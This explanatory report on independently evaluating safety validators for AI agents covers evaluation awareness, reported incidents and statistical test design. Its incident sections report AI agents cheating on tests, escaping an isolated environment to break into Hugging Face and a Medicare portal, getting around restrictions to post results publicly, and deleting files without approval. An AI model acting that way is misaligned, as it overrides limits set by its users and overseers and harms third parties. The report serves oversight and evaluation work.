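Few outsiders have access to a company's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the chat experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Each of three newer models wrote new replies to 100,000 of them. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the simulation to pick the better of two models was correct in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

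This accuracy is surprisingly good for conversations more than a year old, and it gives outside testers a rough way to rank common problems. Hiding the models' reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. The experiment covered only chat, and no comparable result exists for agents with tools. It's also unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since its conversations were with OpenAI's.

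### Evaluation awareness

Forecasts can also fail because a model recognises a test and behaves differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Suppose the airline's agent makes forbidden cancellations in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and 2% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the airline will measure a rate of 2.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%). If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate with real customers will be 9.6%.

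OpenAI's researchers measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to read each finished conversation and decide whether it was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for metagaming (any reasoning about how the model is being supervised or scored). The table shows the share of conversations or tasks that each method flagged.

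| | Judged to be a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows that the tests are recognisable, but not that the model recognised them while it was working. The copy was answering a direct question, and it relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style wording. The results in the second column depend heavily on the task. Most of the 26.8% came from one test, which gave the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned an alignment test.

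Deployment Simulation and real conversations gave similar results on all three measures, which strongly supports starting from real use. However, the comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own chat conversations, so it may be a best case. A simulated customer who keeps asking the airline agent for forbidden cancellations would probably look much more like a test.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. During OpenAI cybersecurity tests in July 2026, several models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. But some had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the answer. This often kept them working on the attack,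 although OpenAI's grader made no such check.

The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant that warning was, and the tests resumed.

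### Three incidents and the tests before them

An incident counts against a pre-release test only if somebody tested the agent first and the test could have revealed the problem. Published accounts often leave it unclear whether both conditions were met. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The catalogue is a good source of new test cases, but it can't be used to calculate how often validators miss dangerous agents, because it leaves out agents that validators stopped and agents that caused no trouble.

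**The Australian Medicare portal.** On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

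Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so it was not a released product that had passed its checks. OpenAI had found the breach by August, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The published timeline starts with the breach and doesn't show whether anyone had tested the agent beforehand. OpenAI staff had seen other agents reach the internet without permission a few weeks earlier, but nothing published links those agents to this one. The available record therefore doesn't support classifying the breach as a missed warning or as a clear case of an untested situation.

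A training or evaluation run can itself cause harm if the agent can reach live systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. This makes the tests safer but less like real use, so their results will depend more on how well the company can imitate the outside world.

Forlini also describes a case in which an internal model got around the access controls of an unnamed government website. The automated grader scoring the model's research task did not consistently treat this behaviour as a problem. If a company used such a grader for both its forecast and its later check, the two could agree and both be wrong.

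OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a clearer example of an untested situation. The company had let some employees use an unreleased model that could work on a problem for very long periods. For one task, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. It spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website, as the general instructions for the task required. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

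OpenAI says its existing evaluations had not captured failures like this, and that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss them. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs. When it replayed a small number of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the actions they missed to be minor. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the same kinds of failure, and it reports no detection rate for new kinds.

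**Deleted files.** In the third case, users of the released model GPT-5.6 Sol reported in July 2026 that it had deleted their files. OpenAI had published a warning in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which is dated 9 July, a week before the company commented on the reports. In tests of coding tasks, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* gives an example from the system card. A user had approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted the work on them. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model during long coding jobs.

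The tests therefore predicted the general kind of problem, and OpenAI released the model with advice on how to manage it. It is less certain whether they predicted these particular deletions. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said the company had looked into "a handful of reports", most involving users who had given the agent full access without the usual protections. The agent tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. This was an error in carrying out a task, whereas the agent that removed the wrong machines had knowingly chosen a substitute.

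A rate also can't be calculated from a handful of reports, because the number of users who ran the agent with full access is unknown. To check the forecast properly, OpenAI would have needed to estimate before release how often the agent would delete files without permission in each access mode, then count such deletions in the same modes after release.

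## How an independent evaluation of a validator should be designed

An evaluation of a validator should let a company deploying an agent, such as an airline, estimate how likely the agent is to be unsafe once the validator has passed it. Each study published so far provides part of the evidence needed for this estimate. Some plant faults, some label runs carefully, and OpenAI's Deployment Simulation study compares forecasts with behaviour after release. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for longer. They use STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, to report whether they chose the threshold in advance, how they handled unclear results, and whether the people reading the test knew the true diagnosis. The same questions apply to validators.

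### Fix the claim and the version

An evaluation should test a claim specific enough to be proved false, because a claim like "checks whether agents are safe" is too vague to test. For example, it could test whether the validator flags at least 90% of customer-service agents that make forbidden cancellations in 1% or more of conversations with insistent customers, and at most 10% of other customer-service agents. The claim needs a cut-off like the 1% because nearly any agent will break a rule eventually. Evaluators who chose different cut-offs could get different recall figures for the same product.

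The claim also has to state what counts as a catch. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a tool, unrelated to Red Hat's tool of the same name, that checks an agent's actions as the agent works and can allow, warn about or block each one. Its developers count a warning as a miss if the tool should have blocked the action, and as a false alarm if the action was fine. Counting every warning as a catch would give the same tool a higher recall.

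The evaluator then has to keep the validator's version fixed, including its language model, prompts and settings, because Praxen's scores shifted when only the model changed. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) compared three open-source scanners that look for malicious code in AI model files. They recorded the exact version of each scanner and took a digital fingerprint of every test file before scanning it, so that they could detect any later change. A maker can update a cloud product during the evaluation, so the evaluator should ask the maker not to, or at least repeat some early cases at the end to see whether the verdicts have changed.

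### Collect agents the validator has not seen

The test set needs agents with planted faults, agents with natural faults and safe agents that look suspicious.

Someone has to check that each planted fault really is a fault. *Tampered ML* (2026) altered the designs of machine-learning studies and asked trained reviewers to choose between the original and the altered version without knowing which was which. The reviewers preferred the original for 123 of 210 items and the altered version for 73, and couldn't decide on 14. Some of the planted flaws may have been harmless, or the reviewers may have overlooked them, and it is hard to tell which with only one reviewer per item. Faults in agents are often easier to confirm. For example, after removing the date check from the airline's cancellation tool, the evaluator can run the agent and see whether it now cancels a three-day-old booking.

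The evaluation needs natural faults because planted ones may be easier or harder to find. In AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A good source of natural faults is the earlier version of an agent that a company has since repaired. If a similar validator found those faults, measured recall on them will be too high, so the evaluator should favour faults found through customer complaints or logs. Generated cases can add variety, since Chen and colleagues found that published benchmarks leave many unsafe patterns uncovered.

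Including safe agents that look suspicious makes the measured false-alarm rate more realistic. For example, an airline agent's cancellation tool might accept any booking, while the booking system behind it rejects cancellations outside the policy. If all the safe agents in the test are simple and have no risky tools, the validator will look better than it is, just as a medical test looks better when researchers compare very ill patients with healthy volunteers. In the test by Lan and colleagues, the scanner ModelAudit caught all 70 groups of malicious files but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups, because they contained custom code that could have been dangerous but wasn't. A test with only ordinary harmless files might not have revealed this weakness.

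The validator's developers must not have used any of the test cases to build or tune it. *Workerville* (2026) tested model judges that look up earlier labelled examples, and kept every run in the test set out of those examples. When the test cases are whole agents, the evaluator should hold back every version of each one, because versions of the same agent share most of their code.

Before sampling, *Workerville* set the test for each of its three judges at 100 safe and 100 unsafe records. An even split measures both recall and false alarms efficiently, but the evaluator then has to recalculate precision for a realistic mix of safe and unsafe records.

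### Label the cases before anyone sees a verdict

Annotators who know that a validator passed an agent may look less hard for faults, which would make their labels agree with the validator too often. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of the software that connects models to tools, used checks written in code as the reference wherever the outcome was visible in the records. For questions that needed judgement, two annotators worked without seeing the automated evaluator's labels, and a third settled their disagreements.

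Im also hid which model had run and which safeguards were on, and published the labels the annotators gave before discussing their differences, so readers can see which cases were contested. However, one annotator was Im and the other worked for the same organisation, which Im lists as a limitation. An evaluator whose result could affect sales should use annotators with no ties to the makers of the validator or the agents.

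Some cases will stay unclear, and it's better to report these separately than to force a label on them. Lan and colleagues did this with ten groups of damaged files, which they left out of the error counts. The evaluator should also remove clues from the material the validator sees, such as the comment in FinBot's code describing a fault as intentional.

### Freeze the threshold and repeat the runs

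A maker that chooses the validator's threshold after seeing the results can pick whichever looks best. This can make a large difference, as the conflicting results for Cisco's skill scanner suggest. The maker should therefore set the threshold on separate practice cases and not change it afterwards.

The rules should also limit retries. If a validator flags an unsafe agent in 90% of independent attempts, a developer who submits the agent five times unchanged has a 41% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9⁵). The evaluator should decide beforehand how to combine repeated verdicts and apply the same rule to safe agents. If the rule is to fail an agent when any run fails it, for example, safe agents will also fail more often.

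Repeated runs show how stable the verdicts are. Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, from a Princeton University project that evaluates agents, gives a measure of consistency that would also work for validators. For a case with $K$ runs, of which a share $\hat{p}$ succeed, it is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the sample variance of the results and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The sample variance of yes-or-no results equals $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ times $K/(K-1)$, so the fraction exceeds 1 whenever the runs disagree, and HAL sets the resulting negative values to 0. Each case therefore scores 1 if all its runs agree and practically 0 otherwise. If a validator gives the same verdict in all five runs on 90 of 100 agents, its consistency is 0.9. The measure treats a split of four to one like a split of three to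 two, so the evaluator should also publish the counts.

### Report each type of harm and every missing verdict

A validator's average error rate can hide a serious weakness in one subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with human labels on 600 attempts to make chatbots give harmful answers. The evaluator missed 23.6% of the successful attempts overall, but 33% of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. Its false-positive rate was 2.3% overall and 7.6% for chemical threats. The human labellers were not experts in these subjects, so the biology figure may partly reflect their mistakes. Even so, the average would mislead a company concerned about biological weapons.

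An evaluation should also report a validator's recall separately for minor and serious faults, because a single figure can hide differences in severity. Princeton HAL, which reports safety separately from its overall reliability score, calculates an agent's risk by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore has the same risk, 0.01, as one with serious violations in 1%. A buyer will usually care which of these agents it is getting, so the two components are more useful than their product.

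An evaluation should report separately how often the validator reached no verdict. ModelScan, another scanner in Lan and colleagues' test, made no errors on the 67 labelled groups of files where it reached a verdict, but it reached no verdict on the other 68, which included 48 of the 70 malicious groups. Its recall is 100% if the groups without a verdict are excluded and 31% (22 of 70) if all the malicious groups are counted.

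### Follow the agents after release

To find out how agents that passed validation behave with real customers, the evaluator can store the verdicts before release and later have people label a random sample of each agent's conversations with those customers. Complaints alone are not enough, because a customer who asked for a forbidden cancellation and got it has no reason to complain.

Following only the released agents shows how many of them turn out to be unsafe, but it can't measure the validator's recall. The company will probably have repaired or shelved the flagged agents, so nobody learns how those versions would have behaved. Medical researchers have the same problem when only some patients get the definitive test. One solution is to have the flagged version propose actions on real requests while a person or the old system does the work. This costs more and doesn't show how customers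 would have reacted to the agent's replies, but it gives flagged and passed agents comparable labels.

### How many cases are enough

If a validator's true recall is $R$, it catches $n$ independent unsafe cases in a row with probability $R^n$. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above $R$, the evaluator needs enough cases to make such a run unlikely:

$$R^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}$$

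For a recall of 90%, this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 cases. The table also shows how many cases are needed if the evaluator allows one or two misses.

| Recall to demonstrate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These bounds are one-sided, which suits a claim that recall is *at least* some value. The two-sided method used to calculate the interval for Im's 11 cases is stricter and would raise the numbers in the first column to 36, 72 and 368.

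The smallest test is often a bad choice for a maker confident in its validator. A validator with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 cases, so it would usually fail to show that its recall is above 90%. With 61 cases and two allowed misses, its chance of passing rises to 41%. The evaluator must choose the number of cases and allowed misses from the table before starting, because adding cases after each miss until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

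The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a validator flags none of 29 safe agents, its false-positive rate is probably below 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 safe agents, with none flagged. Each type of harm also needs its own cases. To demonstrate recall above 90% for each of five types, the evaluator needs at least 145 unsafe cases in total, or at least 1,495 for recall above 99%.

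All these numbers assume independent cases. Im, who ran each task 24 times, calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single conversations. Lan and colleagues grouped their 170 files into 145 families and counted renamed copies of a file once. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of runs, $m$ is the number of runs per case and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same case. With 30 cases, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent ones. That isn't quite enough to show a recall above 95%, even with no misses.

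A similar calculation limits how often a single agent is likely to break a rule, given a set of test runs with no violations. If an agent violates the rule in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$. After 300 test conversations without a forbidden cancellation, the airline can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For an airline with 100,000 such conversations a year, this still allows up to 1,000 forbidden cancellations.

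The bound applies only to situations like those tested, and only if the judge catches every violation. If the judge catches a share $r$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(rn)$. If it catches half, the same 300 clean conversations show only that the violation rate is below 2%.

### What a pass is worth

Once the evaluator has measured recall $R$ and the false-positive rate $F$, a buyer can calculate how likely a passed agent is to be unsafe. The calculation also needs the share of agents that were unsafe before the check, $\pi$:

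$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R) + (1-\pi)(1-F)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 agents, of which 50 are unsafe, using two invented validators.

| | Recall 90%, false alarms 10% | Recall 6.5%, false alarms 0.4% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe agents flagged | 45 | about 3 |
| Safe agents flagged | 95 | about 4 |
| Agents passed | 860 | about 993 |
| Unsafe agents among those passed | 5 (0.6%) | about 47 (4.7%) |
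| Share of flags that are correct | 32% | 46% |

A pass from the first validator lowers the chance that an agent is unsafe from 5% to 0.6%. A pass from the second lowers it only to 4.7%, so the buyer learns almost nothing. Yet the second validator could look better in an advertisement, because it raises far fewer false alarms and a larger share of its flags are correct. It would also label about 95% of agents correctly, compared with 90% for the first.

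The first validator also flags 95 safe agents, so someone has to examine all 140 flagged agents to find the 45 unsafe ones. That much review may be reasonable for agents that can move money or cancel flights, but excessive for one that drafts meeting notes.

The probability that a passed agent is safe also depends on the starting share of unsafe agents. If half of the 1,000 agents were unsafe, the first validator would pass 50 unsafe agents and 450 safe ones, so 10% of the passed agents would be unsafe. A validator's maker therefore cannot state one probability that applies to every customer. Each buyer needs to estimate the starting share among its own agents, which it could do by having people thoroughly review a random sample of them.

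### Who pays, chooses the cases and publishes

A validator's maker can influence its evaluation without altering any results, for example by suggesting easy cases or keeping a bad report private. The table compares arrangements that are in use or planned.

| Who tests | Example | Who chose the cases | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's developers | AgentTrust (2026) | The developers | Full | The developers |
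| A developer with a blinded auditor | Anthropic's sabotage test (2026) | Anthropic researchers | Results of automated audits, without the models' identities | Anthropic |
| Academics | Xiong and Zhang's scanner test (2026) | The researchers | Public skills and scanner results | The researchers |
| A company outside the tool's maker | Lan and colleagues at eBay (2026) | The researchers | Open-source scanners | The researchers and their employer |
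| A paid auditor | Illinois audits, from 2028 | The auditor, within the law's scope | Materials the audit reasonably requires | The developer, which may redact the report |
| Government | US cyber tests under a 2026 order | Federal agencies | The model for up to 30 days, if its developer agrees | Federal agencies, which classify the tests |

Self-testing is quick and gives the tester full access, but developers tend to think of the problems they built the tool to catch. AgentTrust's developers call this "self-refereeing". To limit it, they kept rules for invented test addresses, such as "attacker.com", out of the product and added 630 scenarios on subjects that their first benchmark left out. They also published the scenarios and labels and invited others to dispute them. Publication is probably the most valuable of these steps, because the developers still assigned the labels themselves.

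Academics can choose hard cases and publish unfavourable results, but they can test only the products they can access. This may explain why most of the independent evidence concerns open-source scanners and public registries rather than commercial products. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish test results, so an evaluator should get written permission to publish before starting.

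The access evaluators have can determine whether they find a problem. In Anthropic's 2025 study of a model with a hidden objective, the three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. An outside evaluator of a validator needs less access than those three teams had, but it does need the full log of each check. Without it, the evaluator can't tell whether the validator missed a fault because it never appeared in the simulation or because the judge failed to catch it.

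A paid evaluator can get more access under a contract but has a reason to please its client. Fixing the fee in advance removes part of this incentive, but the evaluator may still hope for next year's contract. It would be better if a group of buyers paid, or if someone other than the validator's maker chose the evaluator. An outside body should hold the test answers until the validator's verdicts are final, and the contract should let the evaluator publish the results whatever they are.

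Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but they can have other ties. Under the US order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider to catch errors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their models and have limited ability to challenge the result.

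The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, because they don't rely on developers' money. Using them would make errors easier to catch. But these centres already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, whose decisions they would be checking.

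The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has similar problems. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outsiders can't judge the quality of tests if they can't see the methods and results.

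### What current rules require

The Illinois law, the New York law and the US executive order do not require measuring a validator's recall or false-positive rate. They also concern the developers of the most powerful models, so they would not apply to an airline that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

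Several of the Act's rules would suit an evaluation of a validator. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the developer chooses the auditor and makes the redactions.

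The main limitation is that the law doesn't require the auditor to measure how many dangerous behaviours the developer's tests miss. Each developer has to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor must describe the audit's methods, assess the developer's internal controls, and check whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow the framework. A developer could therefore run every test it promised and get a good audit report even if the tests had low recall.

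Some auditors may go further. The law firm Cooley expects AI audits to include checking that safeguards work (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). A developer could also promise in its framework to measure the recall of its tests, and the auditor would then have to check whether it had done so.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). When developers release a model, they must summarise the results of their assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer could satisfy this by naming an evaluator and summarising its findings, without reporting how often the evaluator's tests miss a danger. Cooley notes that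 neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order signed in June 2026, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Under the voluntary federal programme, developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence and doesn't mention error rates.

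The framework that followed might mention them, but the public can't check. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not release it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The administration had agreed to produce records after a non-profit sued under freedom-of-information law. It later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

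Some rules elsewhere apply to ordinary products. Cooley describes the European Union's requirement that makers of certain high-risk systems show that the systems comply with its rules, and a Vietnamese law that requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment. Its summary mentions no error rates for the tests. Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, but the certifier checks how a company manages its AI systems, not how many unsafe agents its validator catches. For now, an airline that wants these figures will have to ask for them in its contract with the maker.

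### Cheaper tests and secret answers

Few buyers could afford the whole protocol, mainly because they would have to pay people to build and check the agents, label the cases and settle disagreements. Computing costs much less. Im spent less than $100 on model fees to generate and judge 2,160 conversations.

A small test is still worth doing because it can quickly expose a bad validator. Suppose a maker claims a recall of 90%, and the airline plants ten independent faults in copies of its own agent. If the claim is true for such faults, the validator has only a 1.3% chance of missing four or more. Four misses would therefore give the airline good reason to reject the claim, after perhaps a few days' work. Catching all ten would not confirm the claim, because it would show only that recall on faults like these is above about 74%.

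The airline can learn more from each planted fault by submitting the agent before and after repairing it. A useful validator should flag the broken version and pass the repaired one. A validator that flags both may be reacting to something they share, such as the presence of a cancellation tool. As another simple check, the airline can give the validator's judge a recorded conversation that contains a forbidden cancellation. Several of the judges in Im's study would have passed such a conversation.

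Makers could share the cost by using one public test set, but developers may tune their validators on it, and the language models inside those validators may learn the cases and answers from the internet. A validator could then recognise a test case without being able to find the same fault in a new agent. Similarly, the simple classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on skills raised far more false alarms on new collections than on familiar ones.

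Keeping the cases secret prevents this but makes errors in them harder to find. Yin and colleagues found scoring defects in published benchmarks, which outsiders could not have done with a secret set. A reasonable compromise is to use a new batch of cases for each round and publish it, with the labels, once the round is over. The evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of the labelled batch beforehand, which reveals nothing about the cases but lets anyone check later that the labels were not changed.

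A secret batch of test agents may stay secret only until its first use, because the maker receives every agent in it if the validator runs on the maker's servers. Lan and colleagues avoided this by running their scanners offline with usage reporting switched off. If a maker doesn't allow that, the evaluator should treat the test agents as public after the first run and build new ones before testing the next version.
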